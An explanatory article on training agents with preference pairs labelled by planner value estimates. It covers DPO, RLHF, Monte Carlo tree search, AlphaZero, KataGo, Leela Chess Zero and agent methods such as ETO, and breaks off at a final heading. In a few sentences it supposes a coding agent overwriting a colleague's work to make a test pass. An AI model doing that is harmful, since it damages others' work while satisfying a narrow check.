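# Agent training in which a planner's value estimates, not people, decide which action is preferred

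## Preference training and value estimates, the background

Preference training adjusts a language model using pairs of outputs that answer the same prompt. One output in each pair is labelled "preferred" and the other "dispreferred", and training shifts probability towards the preferred one. Researchers developed the method for goals that are hard to express as a formula, such as a helpful tone or a good summary, and at first people compared the outputs and chose the labels. Developers have since applied it to agents, which are language models that work through a task in many steps by running commands, clicking on web pages or editing files. In some agent training pipelines, the labels come from a planner instead of people. The planner is a procedure that looks ahead by trying or simulating actions and scores each by what follows. These pipelines combine a training method from research on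 human preferences with a scoring method from research on games and control.

### From comparisons to a score

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained simulated robots and Atari-playing agents on human comparisons. A person watched two clips of behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and picked the better one, called them equal, or said they couldn't be compared. The researchers left pairs that couldn't be compared out of the dataset. Each answer took three to five seconds on average. The researchers asked for comparisons instead of grades because people's comparisons were much more consistent.

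To train on comparisons, developers first turn them into numbers. The usual tool is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives every output $y$ a hidden score $r(y)$ and predicts the chance that a judge prefers one output to another:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \frac{e^{r(y_1)}}{e^{r(y_1)} + e^{r(y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(y_1) - r(y_2)\big)$$

The symbol $\sigma$ stands for the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If one summary has a score of 2 and another a score of 1, the model predicts that a judge will choose the higher-scoring summary 73 percent of the time. Scores of 12 and 11 give the same prediction because it depends only on the difference. Chess ratings similarly use the difference between two players' Elo points to estimate the chance that one beats the other.

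The Bradley-Terry model treats people as noisy judges who share a consistent underlying scale. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) shows how this consistency can fail when several people label the same data. If three people rank three answers 3-1-2, 2-3-1 and 1-2-3, a majority puts answer 1 above 2, 2 above 3, and 3 above 1. No set of scores can reproduce these majority preferences, even though each person's ranking is consistent. A planner that assigns one number to each action cannot produce such a cycle, so in that narrow respect its labels fit the Bradley-Terry model better than human labels do.

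Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses the score as a training target. Developers start from a model that already follows instructions and collect human comparisons of its answers. They fit a reward model to those comparisons, usually a language model with a final layer that outputs a single number. Then the language model generates fresh answers, the reward model scores them, and training maximises

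$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the answer, $\pi_\theta$ the model in training and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ the reference policy, which is the model before this stage of training. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, measures how far the model's distribution over answers has moved from that of the reference policy, and $\beta$ sets how strongly this change is penalized. The penalty matters because a reward model is accurate only for answers similar to those that people compared. It also keeps the model from producing only a few high-scoring answers.

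### The DPO loss

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to leave out the separate reward model. The penalised objective has a known best solution, in which the probability of an answer equals its reference probability times $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, divided by a normalising constant $Z(x)$. Turning that equation round expresses the reward through the policy:

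$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The constant $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible answer, which makes it far too expensive to compute. But it depends only on the prompt, and the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so it cancels. What remains is the loss of direct preference optimization (DPO). It is easiest to read with a symbol $s(y)$ for how much likelier training has made an output than it was under the reference policy:

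$$s(y) = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

The loss compares this shift for the two outputs in each pair:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log \sigma\Big(\beta\,\big[s(y_w) - s(y_l)\big]\Big)\Big]$$

- $\mathcal{D}$ is the dataset of preference pairs, and $\mathbb{E}$ takes the average over it.
- $y_w$ is the preferred output (the "winner") and $y_l$ the dispreferred one (the "loser").
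- $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training gives to output $y$ after prompt $x$, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is the probability under the reference policy.
- $\beta$ is the same price of departure as in RLHF.

Suppose training has made the preferred answer 1.5 times as likely as it was under the reference policy and the dispreferred answer half as likely, with $\beta = 0.1$. The expression inside $\sigma$ is then $0.1 \times (\ln 1.5 - \ln 0.5) = 0.11$. The logistic function turns this into 0.527, and the loss on the pair is 0.640, down from 0.693 before training. Pairs that the model still orders wrongly change its parameters more. Lambert (2025) points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the method otherwise gives every pair equal weight, so a narrow preference and an obvious one enter the formula identically.

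Because the DPO loss depends only on the gap between the preferred and dispreferred outputs, training often lowers the probability of both, lowering the dispreferred one further. This shifts probability to other outputs. Zeng and colleagues give a toy case in which the reference policy splits its probability evenly between answers 1 and 2, never produces answer 3, and the only preference pair ranks 1 above 2. A model can minimise the loss in this case while giving most of its probability to answer 3, which is not in the preference data.

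The loss has no term for who or what preferred $y_w$ to $y_l$. Rafailov and colleagues include human labelling in their outline of the method, but as a step in preparing the dataset. A developer can therefore change the labeller without changing the training code.

According to Lambert, most popular datasets for DPO and related methods now contain a strong language model's judgments of other models' outputs. For the open models Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, developers took the preferred answers from a model with 32 billion parameters and the dispreferred answers from a model in the same family with 0.6 billion, so the model that wrote an answer determines its label.

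Christiano and colleagues, whose work began the modern method, also ran their reward-model pipeline with a program in place of the human labeller. The program chose whichever clip had earned more of the task's true reward. On the robot tasks, human labels generally ranged from half as efficient as the program's to equally efficient. People did clearly better on one robot, apparently because they were told to favour clips in which it stood upright, which proved to be useful guidance. They also did better in the racing game Enduro, where the game's own reward was hard to reach by random exploration but people gave credit for any progress towards overtaking. Each human result rests on a single training run, so the efficiency figures are rough. Still, the same training procedure worked with both labellers, and the differences in results came from what the labels contained.

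That program added up the reward inside a clip and stopped there. A planner's label also depends on what happens afterwards.

### Q, V and advantage in one example

Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect reward, has standard terms for describing actions and their consequences. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) applies them to language models. A state is the situation at a given moment, an action is a move available in that state, and a transition rule gives the next state. The reward is a number attached to each step. A policy assigns a probability to every action in every state. A discount factor $\gamma$, at most 1, reduces the weight of later rewards when it is below 1. When $\gamma = 1$, a correct answer earns the same reward whether it takes 300 tokens or 300,000.

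Text generation fits this scheme, with the text so far as the state and the next token (a word or part of a word) as the action. But no outside rule supplies a reward for a chat reply, so developers learn one from human data.

For some tasks, a verifier can decide whether the result counts as a success. An outcome reward depends only on that decision and arrives only at the end of the task. Zeng and colleagues report that the developers of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 used test cases as the verifier for programming questions and needed no reward model for that stage. Developers can also train an outcome reward model, which, according to Lambert, predicts at every token whether the finished answer will be correct. Its training labels depend only on the final answer, so a faulty step in a solution that ends correctly is still labeled "correct".

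Suppose a coding agent has to make a failing test pass. The outcome reward is 1 if the test passes at the end and 0 otherwise, and $\gamma$ is 1. In the opening state, the agent can either read the error log or edit the code immediately. Under its current policy, it reads the log 40 percent of the time and edits immediately the other 60 percent. A rollout is one run of the agent from a chosen point to the end of the task. Over very many rollouts, the agent succeeds 80 percent of the time after reading the log and 30 percent of the time after editing immediately.

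The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines three quantities that this example fills in. The action value $Q(s,a)$ is the expected total reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy from then on. Here it is 0.80 for reading the log and 0.30 for editing at once. The state value $V(s)$ is the expected total reward from following the policy from the start:

$$V(s) = 0.4 \times 0.80 + 0.6 \times 0.30 = 0.50$$

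The advantage is the difference, $Q(s,a) - V(s)$. Reading the log has an advantage of $+0.30$ and editing at once has $-0.20$.

With a reward of 1 or 0 at the end and no discounting, $Q$ is the success rate, the fraction of rollouts through an action that pass the verifier. $Q$ also depends on the policy. An agent that was better at repairing its own hasty edits would have a higher $Q$ for editing at once, even though the action and the code were the same. $Q$ is a "value" only in the sense of a forecast of future reward. Lambert warns that papers on RLHF use the word both in this sense and to mean a moral principle, often without saying which.

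### Tree search by hand

In practice nobody knows these success rates in advance, and rollouts cost time and money. Monte Carlo tree search is a planner that decides where to spend a limited number of them. It builds a tree with the current state at the root and a branch for each action it has tried, and it keeps a visit count and an average result for every node. Bandyopadhyay, Bhattacharjee and Ekbal (2025), in *Thinking Machines*, describe the four steps of each pass:

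1. **Selection.** Start at the root and follow the most promising branches until reaching a node with an untried action.
2. **Expansion.** Add a node for one untried action.
3. **Rollout.** Let a policy act from the new node until the task ends, and note the outcome.
4. **Backpropagation.** Update the visit count and the average of every node on the path back to the root.

"Most promising" needs a formula. A common choice, known as UCT, adds a bonus for neglected branches to the average result so far:

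$$\text{score} = \hat{Q} + c\,\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{n}}$$

$\hat{Q}$ is the branch's average result, $n$ is its number of visits, $N$ is its parent's number of visits, and $c$ sets the weight of exploration. With $c = \sqrt{2}$, five passes for the coding agent could go as follows.

| Pass | Score, read log | Score, edit at once | Node added | Rollout | Read log, successes/visits | Edit at once, successes/visits |
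|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | – | Read log | Success | 1/1 | – |
| 2 | – | – | Edit at once | Failure | 1/1 | 0/1 |
| 3 | 2.18 | 1.18 | Read log, then change the function it names | Failure | 1/2 | 0/1 |
| 4 | 1.55 | 1.48 | Read log, then rerun with more detail | Success | 2/3 | 0/1 |
| 5 | 1.63 | 1.67 | Edit at once, then rerun the test | Success | 2/3 | 1/2 |

The first two passes try each opening action once. In passes 3 and 4, reading the log has the higher score, so the tree grows below it. By pass 5, editing immediately has still been tried only once, so its bonus is large enough to outweigh its worse results, and the search returns to it.

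After five passes, the value estimates are 0.67 for reading the log and 0.50 for editing at once. The order matches that of the true values, 0.80 and 0.30, though the gap is much too small. The order is also partly luck. If the rollout in pass 4 had failed, the estimates would have been 0.33 and 0.50, and the worse action would have ranked higher. More passes make such reversals rarer. Many planners also replace the rollout with a neural network that estimates a new node's value directly. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Synthesizing Functions in Higher-Order Logic* (2019) describes this change, which the game-playing program AlphaZero made famous.

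A finished search already contains two actions from the same state and a ranking of them, which is all a preference pair needs. Bandyopadhyay and colleagues describe work on mathematical reasoning that uses search results this way. One intermediate state is preferred to another if it leads to the correct answer more often, which saves the expense of human annotation. Agent Q, a web-browsing agent, applies the same idea to actions on web pages.

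The designers of preference training expected people to supply the labels, but a planner's value estimates can supply them instead. For the coding agent, "read the log" would become $y_w$ and "edit at once" would become $y_l$, and the DPO loss would be the same as if a programmer had looked at both and chosen. A programmer might well have made the same choice, but perhaps because the hasty edit overwrote a colleague's work, which a success rate based only on whether the test passes doesn't measure.

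## Expert iteration and AlphaZero, where search results become training targets

A search like the one for the coding agent ranks actions, but the agent has to search again the next time it meets a failing test. Distillation preserves the result by training the policy to pick the top-ranked action without searching. Game programs learned this way in 2017, years before DPO, and the most famous of them, AlphaZero, used no human comparisons or human games.

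### A fast policy and a slow search

Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, built distillation into a loop and named it expert iteration. The loop needs an apprentice, a neural network that looks at a position and immediately outputs a probability for every move. It also needs an expert, a tree search that uses the apprentice as a guide and takes far longer. Each round has four steps:

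1. The apprentice plays games against itself, and the program collects positions from those games.
2. The expert searches from each position and records the moves it favours.
3. Training fits a new apprentice to the expert's choices.
4. The new apprentice guides the search in the next round, which makes the expert stronger.

Progress depends on how much better the expert plays than the apprentice, and on how much of that gap the new apprentice closes. Iterated amplification, a proposal from AI safety research, also alternates between slow improvement and fast imitation.

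Anthony and colleagues tested the method on Hex, a board game in which each player tries to connect two opposite edges with a chain of stones. They began with a plain tree search running 10,000 simulations per move. A network trained on 400,000 of its moves played about as well as the search, winning 87 of 162 games. They then used the network to guide the search. The guided search won 97 percent of its games against the plain one, although running the network halved its speed. Doubling the number of simulations in the plain search had raised its win rate to only 56 percent. After full training from scratch, the program beat MoHex 1.0, a former champion.

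The researchers also compared two ways of writing down what the search had found. Suppose the search spends 5,200 of its 10,000 simulations on one move and 4,800 on another. A chosen-action target records only the winner, so the network learns to give the first move probability 1. A visit-count target records the shares, 0.52 and 0.48:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_a \frac{n(s,a)}{n(s)} \log \pi(a \mid s)$$

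Here $n(s,a)$ is the number of simulations that tried action $a$ in state $s$, and $n(s)$ is the total. Networks trained on the two targets predicted the search's top move about equally well, with error rates of 47.0 percent for chosen-action targets and 47.7 percent for visit counts. But the visit-count network was stronger by about 50 Elo points, which corresponds to winning 57 percent of games. Anthony and colleagues attribute the difference to how the targets penalize mistakes. With visit counts, a mistake between two nearly equal moves adds little to the loss, so training concentrates on positions where the choice matters. A preference pair is closer to the chosen-action target, since it records which of two actions is preferred but not by how much.

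### AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero

AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind announced in October 2017, ran a similar loop on a much larger scale. It played Go, in which two players place stones on a 19-by-19 board and the player who controls more of the board at the end wins. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes a single network that takes a position $s$ and outputs a probability $p_a$ for each move and a value $v$. The value predicts the result for the player to move, on a scale from $-1$ (certain loss) to $+1$ (certain win). The network's weights start out random.

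To choose a move, the program runs 1,600 simulations from the current position. Each one walks down the search tree, at every step taking the action with the highest score under a rule called PUCT:

$$Q(s,a) + c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1 + N(s,a)}$$

- $Q(s,a)$ is the average value of the positions that earlier simulations reached through action $a$.
- $P(s,a)$ is the prior, the probability that the network gave the action before any search.
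- $N(s,a)$ counts the visits to the action so far, and the sum under the root counts the visits to all actions.
- $c$ sets the weight of exploration.

The prior is the main addition to the UCT rule and strongly affects which moves the search tries. After 100 simulations with $c = 1.1$, an untried move with a prior of 0.30 gets a bonus of 3.3, while one with a prior of 0.01 gets 0.11. Since values never exceed 1, the search will try the first move but may never try the second. AlphaGo Zero therefore mixes random noise into the priors at the root, with a weight of 25 percent, so that the search sometimes tries unlikely moves.

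When a simulation reaches a position outside the tree, the network's value $v$ takes the place of a rollout result. Once the simulations are finished, the visit counts become a policy:

$$\pi_a \propto N(s,a)^{1/\tau}$$

For the first 30 moves of a game, the program sets the temperature $\tau$ to 1, so each candidate move's probability is its share of the visits. For the rest of the game, the program uses the limit $\tau \to 0$, which puts all the probability on the most visited move. Visit counts are more reliable than the $Q$ averages, because a move can have a high average after two lucky visits but gets hundreds of visits only if its average stays high.

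The program plays both sides until the game ends and the rules determine a winner. Every position then gets a label $z$, which is $+1$ if the player to move there went on to win and $-1$ otherwise. Training minimises a combined loss:

$$l = (z - v)^2 - \pi^{\top}\log p + c\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The first term pulls the value output towards the game result. The second pulls the move probabilities towards the search policy. The third, scaled by the constant $c$, keeps the network's parameters $\theta$ small to prevent overfitting. Suppose the network predicted a value of 0.2 for a game that the player won, and gave two moves probabilities of 0.5 each where the search policy gave them 0.8 and 0.2. The value term would be 0.64 and the policy term 0.69. If the network matched the search policy exactly, the policy term would fall to 0.50.

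The value term shares a weakness with outcome rewards on reasoning tasks, because every move in a won game gets the same $+1$, including blunders. Much of this error averages out over millions of games. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in its first three days, then won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. In a larger run of 40 days, the network without search had an Elo rating of 3,055 and the full program 5,185. The training loop depends on this gap, which means the network can still improve a lot by learning from search results.

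For comparison, the team trained an identical network to predict the moves of human experts. This network predicted human moves more accurately than the self-taught one, but the self-taught player was beating it within 24 hours of training. The training target determined whether the program became better at matching human moves or at winning.

Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues also point to a precursor, classification-based reinforcement learning. It ran many rollouts for each action, labeled the action with the highest average value as a positive example and all the others as negative, and trained a policy to tell them apart. These labels came from value estimates and closely resemble the preference pairs used in current agent pipelines.

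Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, extended AlphaGo Zero to chess and shogi (Japanese chess) under the name AlphaZero. AlphaZero kept the same training loss but always generated training data with its latest network, whereas a new AlphaGo Zero network first had to win more than 55 percent of 400 test games. Against Stockfish, a leading chess program, AlphaZero won 28 of 100 games, drew 72 and lost none.

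Chess games can end in draws, so AlphaZero estimates the expected outcome, with $z = 0$ for a draw, whereas AlphaGo Zero estimated the chance of winning. On this scale, a certain draw is worth the same as a coin flip between winning and losing. A player who needs only a draw to secure a title would prefer the certain draw, but the search cannot correct the outcome values the developers chose.

### What the visit counts optimise

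Visit counts seem an odd thing to imitate, since they mix what the search found with its own schedule for exploring. Grill and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization*, showed that they nonetheless approximate the solution of a definite problem. Write $p$ for the network's policy before the search and $y$ for any candidate policy. The visit shares approach the policy $\bar\pi$ that maximises

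$$\sum_a y(a)\,Q(a) \;-\; \lambda_N\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p \,\|\, y\big), \qquad \lambda_N = c\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{|A| + N}$$

where $N$ is the number of simulations and $|A|$ the number of available actions. The first part is the average value of the candidate policy. The second is a penalty for departing from what the network already did, and it shrinks as the search gets longer.

The connection comes from the selection rule. Each visit to a move lowers its exploration bonus, so the search keeps adding visits to whichever move has the highest score, and the scores are driven together. *Accelerating Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Optimized Posterior Policies* (2026) describes the optimal policy as essentially the one that makes the scores of all actions equal. If $\alpha$ is this common score, then $Q(a) + \lambda_N\, p(a)/y(a) = \alpha$ for every action, and solving for $y$ gives

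$$\bar\pi(a) = \frac{\lambda_N\, p(a)}{\alpha - Q(a)}$$

with $\alpha$ set so that the probabilities add up to 1.

RLHF penalises $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ with the new policy first and the reference policy second. AlphaZero's implicit objective puts the old policy first, which Grill and colleagues call a reversed KL divergence. With the RLHF order, the solution would be proportional to $p(a)\,e^{Q(a)/\lambda_N}$, the same form as the optimum behind DPO with value in place of reward. With the old policy first, the penalty grows without limit as the new policy's probability for any action the old policy might choose approaches zero. When the value gap is large, weaker moves therefore keep more of their probability than they would under the RLHF order.

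The table shows this calculation for a position with two moves. The network has been playing A 90 percent of the time and B 10 percent, the search runs 800 simulations, $c$ is 1, and the value estimates stay fixed. Because values run from $-1$ to $+1$, one percentage point of winning chance equals 0.02 of value.

| B's advantage in winning chance | B's share, old policy first (AlphaZero) | B's share, new policy first (as in RLHF) |
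|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 10% |
| 1 point | 19% | 16% |
| 5 points | 70% | 65% |
| 10 points | 84% | 97% |

The number of simulations matters as much as the values. With 50 simulations instead of 800, an advantage of 5 points raises B's share only to 23 percent, because the penalty is almost four times as large. Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, noticed the same effect while building the Go program KataGo. A small search usually stays close to the prior, so the policy improves slowly. This also applies to language agents, for which each simulation can require minutes of running code and 50 simulations would be a lot.

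Grill and colleagues concluded that programs should train on the exact solution $\bar\pi$ instead of the visit counts. When a search finds a strong reply late, its value estimates change at once, but the counts reflect the reply only after many more visits. Their modified AlphaZero reliably outperformed the original on Atari games and control tasks, and its performance dropped much less when simulations were few.

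Wu used a different method to get a cleaner training target. KataGo forces extra visits to unusual moves so that the search can discover good ones, then subtracts those visits before training unless the move proved worthwhile. Without the subtraction, the network would learn to imitate the search's exploration. In a two-day comparison, a version without the forced visits or the subtraction needed about 1.25 times as much training to reach the same strength.

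### When two moves win equally often

The first row of the table, where A and B have the same value, matters most for what such training can learn. There, $Q$ does not affect the choice between them, so the search visits the move with the larger $p(a)/(1+N(a))$. Of 800 visits, about 720 go to A and 80 to B. The target is then the old policy, so training on it changes nothing. Wu mentions this property in a footnote and reports that it seemed important for stable learning in informal tests.

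Two settings in AlphaGo Zero change this pattern. Noise at the root shifts the visits slightly and, over many searches, weakens a strong preference in the network. A temperature near zero strengthens the preference by giving the whole target to A, the move with the most visits. Neither setting depends on which move is better. In a tie, the search prefers A only because the network already gave it a higher probability.

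In AlphaGo Zero, such an inclination came from random starting weights and earlier self-play. A language model's inclinations come largely from text that people wrote, and they may include good working habits. Suppose a coding agent makes a backup before editing in 90 percent of cases. If the backup has no effect on the success rate, training on visit shares leaves the habit roughly as it was. Now suppose the agent has a step limit, and making backups lowers its chance of finishing by 5 percentage points. Because the value estimate gives no credit for the backup itself, one round of search and training would cut backups to about 30 percent of cases, by the same arithmetic as in the table.

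### Slack moves and endless endgames

A program that maximises only its chance of winning ignores the margin of victory, which people noticed in strong game programs because the play looked strange. In May 2017, a later version of AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player, by half a point, the smallest possible margin (Future of Go Summit, *Day 1*, 2017). DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis explained at the press conference that "AlphaGo always tries to maximize its probability of winning" rather than its margin (VentureBeat, *Google's AlphaGo barely beat the top Go player because it avoids risks*, 2017). If one move wins by 20 points in 95 percent of continuations and another wins by half a point in 96 percent, the program chooses the second move.

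Professional players had seen signs of this a year earlier. *Four More Games* (Kierulf, 2016) recounts that one professional called AlphaGo's 80th move in its first game against Lee Sedol "slack". Kierulf wondered whether the program had calculated that it was ahead and was removing Lee's remaining chances in that part of the board. That would be a kind of caution, though only about losing the game. Okun, who reported from the 2017 match, describes another consequence. DeepMind had estimated that its newest version could give the older one a three-stone head start, but professionals suspected that the figure didn't translate to games against people, because the program that received the stones would play slowly once it was ahead and let its opponent catch up.

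Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero, often reached winning endgames and then delayed the win. A user in the forum thread *Leela (lack of) endgame technique?* complained that it gave away pieces for nothing and played properly only when the fifty-move rule was about to apply. Under that rule, a player can claim a draw after fifty moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move. A win in 20 moves and a win in 120 both give $z = +1$, so until the deadline approaches, almost every sensible move has the same value, which does little to steer the search towards the direct win. In a 2020 thread on the project's own forum, *Does someone have any ideas how to improve the endgame play?*, one participant wrote that "the games are just ugly" but that endgame results were already good.

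In response, Leela Chess Zero's *Lc0 v0.25 has been released* (2020) introduced a "moves left head", a network output that predicts how much longer the game will last. The developers hoped to use it in the search to choose shorter routes to a win and reduce what they called "shuffling". They also planned to use it while generating training games, so that the network would learn to avoid shuffling even when the search no longer used the prediction. This plan relies on distillation, in which the policy is trained on search results and so learns to follow a criterion added to the search while it generates the training data.

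KataGo's developer changed the score itself. Wu wanted a program that people could use to analyse their games, and one that played sensibly in handicap games, where one side starts far behind. To the usual $+1$ for a win and $-1$ for a loss, KataGo's search adds a bonus for the final score difference $x$:

$$u(x) = \mathrm{sign}(x) + c\,\frac{2}{\pi}\arctan\!\left(\frac{x - x_0}{b}\right)$$

The width of the board is $b$, and $x_0$ is the score difference that the network predicts when the search begins. The constant $c$ was 0.5 for the first two days of training and 0.4 after that. Any win counts for more than any loss. The arctangent flattens out far from $x_0$, so KataGo gets more credit for likely improvements in the score than for small chances of a huge win.

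The bonus can lead the search to lose games it could have won. With $c = 0.4$, $x_0 = 0$ and a full-size board, a half-point win is worth 1.01, a win by 20.5 points 1.21 and a half-point loss $-1.01$. The search would therefore give up a certain half-point win to try for the 20.5-point win if the risk of a half-point loss were below about 9 percent. Someone who wants instructive games may accept that risk, but it shouldn't be accepted in tournament play.

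KataGo's network also learns to predict the final score and the owner of each point on the board. These predictions are separate from the bonus, so a network can predict the margin in detail while the search gives it no weight. Without these predictions, training took about 1.65 times as long to reach the same strength, because the result of a lost game gives little information about where the network went wrong, and a wrong prediction about one corner links the error to that corner. Wu also added a tie-breaker, a tiny bias towards passing when further play would leave the score unchanged, which slightly shortened the end of the game.

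AlphaGo was correct to ignore the margin of victory, because the rules of Go count a half-point win as a full win, and a program that gives the margin any weight will sometimes risk a game it could have won. The pieces that Leela gives away in a won endgame don't matter to anyone after the game either. The rules list everything that counts, and the program can apply them to any finished game, so its verifier matches its goal almost exactly. AlphaGo Zero still needed one adjustment. Human scoring rules are not well defined when a game stops before the players have settled the boundaries, so its developers trained it under Tromp-Taylor rules, which a computer can apply to any final position, and used Chinese rules in matches. A test suite matches what a programmer wants much less closely. If an agent overwrites a colleague's work to pass a test, the lost work still matters afterward.

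### From games to language models

In 2022, Zelikman and colleagues applied a simpler form of this loop to language models in STaR (Self-Taught Reasoner). The model writes out its reasoning for many questions with known answers. The developers discard the solutions that end in a wrong answer, fine-tune the model on the rest, and repeat. For questions the model gets wrong, they give it the answer and have it write reasoning that leads there. The expert is the model plus a filter, with no tree search, and it does better than the model alone because the filter removes failures.

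Luong and colleagues described reinforced fine-tuning in 2024. It starts with ordinary training on worked solutions. The model then samples its own solutions, and reinforcement learning adjusts it according to whether the final answers are correct. Wrong answers therefore also influence the training, whereas STaR discards them. Both methods treat a clean derivation and a rambling one as equally good if they reach the right answer, much as Leela's training treated quick and slow wins.

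Training on sampled solutions that a verifier has checked has since become a standard stage in building reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1. Most of this training uses no search tree, but research on tree search continues. *Accelerating Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Optimized Posterior Policies* (January 2026) builds on the solution that Grill and colleagues derived and computes it efficiently with Newton's method. *Language Models as Implicit Tree Search* (2025) runs DPO alongside a second language model whose way of generating answers is, in the limit, equivalent to an AlphaZero-like search. The combination outperformed ordinary DPO variants at matching human preferences, and outperformed language models with explicit tree search at mathematical reasoning and planning.

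## How agent pipelines turn success rates into preference pairs

STaR and reinforced fine-tuning score each solution separately by its final answer. From 2024, several research groups instead compared the outcomes of agents' runs and turned the comparisons into preference pairs for DPO. The labels in these pairs are value-based, meaning a program chooses the "preferred" option from success rates or value estimates and no person compares the two. The first methods labelled complete runs, while later ones labelled single steps, which requires a much better estimate of what each step contributes.

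### Whole runs

In *Trial and Error*, Song, Yin and colleagues (2024) paired complete runs using a method called exploration-based trajectory optimization (ETO). It starts with an agent trained to imitate expert runs. The agent attempts every training task once, and the environment scores each attempt between 0 and 1. A program compares this score with that of the expert run on the same task, marks the higher-scoring run as preferred, and discards ties. After DPO training on these pairs, the agent attempts the tasks again and produces new failures to learn from.

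People contributed little to these labels. For WebShop, a simulated online shop, the expert runs came from a few human demonstrations and from GPT-4, whose runs counted only if they scored above 0.7. The shop's software scores a purchase by how well the product's attributes and price match the request. In one task, the agent had to buy a hair growth treatment in the colour "3pc" for less than $40. The imitation-trained agent bought a suitable product without selecting the colour and scored 0.5. After ETO training, the agent clicked "3pcs" before buying and scored 1.

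With Llama-2-7B-Chat as the base model, ETO raised the average WebShop score from 63.1 to 67.4 out of 100. In ScienceWorld, a text game about school science experiments, the score on unfamiliar task variants rose from 53.0 to 65.0. Adding the agent's successful runs to the imitation data raised the scores to only 63.6 and 54.3, so the failed runs held useful information. More rounds of training eventually made the agents worse, which Song and colleagues attribute to overfitting on a fixed set of tasks and expert runs. The method also needed an agent that was already competent. When Song and colleagues skipped the imitation stage and built preference pairs from an untrained model's runs, its WebShop score fell from 17.9 to 12.5.

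A label on a whole run applies to every action in it. The DPO loss adds up the change in log-probability over all the actions, so training on a failed run makes both the mistake and the sensible steps before it less likely. Song and colleagues acknowledge that their method treats the agent as if it had gone wrong from the first action.

The researchers also tried labelling single actions. The program replayed the first few steps of an expert run, let the agent choose the next action and finish the task, and then ranked the expert's and agent's actions by the final scores of their runs. With the same training settings as before, the average WebShop score fell to 8.3. A learning rate ten times lower and a stronger penalty for departing from the reference policy raised it to 62.8, still slightly below the imitation-trained agent's score. The researchers suspected that the final score was too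 inaccurate a measure of a single action's quality.

Comparing two actions by running each once can produce many wrong labels. If one action leads to success 55 percent of the time and the other 50 percent, and ties are discarded, the worse action will win 45 percent of the remaining comparisons. Even for the coding agent, whose two opening actions succeed 80 and 30 percent of the time, about one label in ten would be wrong.

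### Steps from a search tree

A search tree reduces this noise by averaging over many rollouts. *Monte Carlo Tree Search Boosts Reasoning via Iterative Preference Learning* (Xie, Goyal and colleagues, 2024), which cites AlphaZero as its inspiration, uses such a tree to label the steps of written solutions to mathematics and science questions. Each branch is one reasoning step. The search follows the PUCT rule and uses the language model's length-adjusted probability for a step as the prior.

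The reward is the sum of an outcome score and a self-evaluation score. The outcome score is $+1$ for a finished solution with a correct answer, $-1$ for one with a wrong answer, and 0 for an unfinished solution. The self-evaluation score is the probability that the model assigns to "correct" when asked about the solution so far. After the search ends, the program picks one branching point at each depth of the tree and pairs its highest-$Q$ step with its lowest-$Q$ step. A tree ten steps deep therefore yields ten preference pairs.

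Because these $Q$ estimates are noisy, Xie and colleagues did not treat the labels as certain. They used a version of DPO that allows for a probability $\alpha$ that the label is the wrong way round, and computed it from the visit counts $N_w$ and $N_l$ of the preferred and dispreferred steps:

$$\alpha = \frac{N_l}{N_w + N_l}$$

If the search visited the preferred step 30 times and the other 10 times, $\alpha$ is 0.25, and the loss on that pair is lowest when the expression inside DPO's logistic function equals $\ln(30/10) \approx 1.1$. With 20 visits each, the loss is lowest when the expression equals zero, so training does not favor either step. The visit counts thus restore some of the information about strength of preference that a pair alone omits.

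The method raised the accuracy of Mistral-7B, a small open model, from 75.9 to 80.7 percent on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and from 28.9 to 32.2 percent on MATH, a set of competition problems. When the search could also use reference solutions, accuracy rose to 81.8 percent on GSM8K and 34.7 percent on MATH. The reference solutions improved the accuracy of the training signals from 81.2 to 97.9 percent.

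Without an example answer in the prompt, the model's self-evaluation scores on MATH separated right from wrong solutions no better than chance. In that setting, fine-grained labels had no clear advantage, since labelling whole solutions with a comparable amount of computing reached 32.9 percent.

On the harder ARC science questions, accuracy reached 76.4 percent when each round of search used the latest model, but only 70.8 percent when all the labels came from the starting model. $Q$ depends on the policy, so an estimate can become outdated as training changes the model.

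### How Agent Q makes a pair

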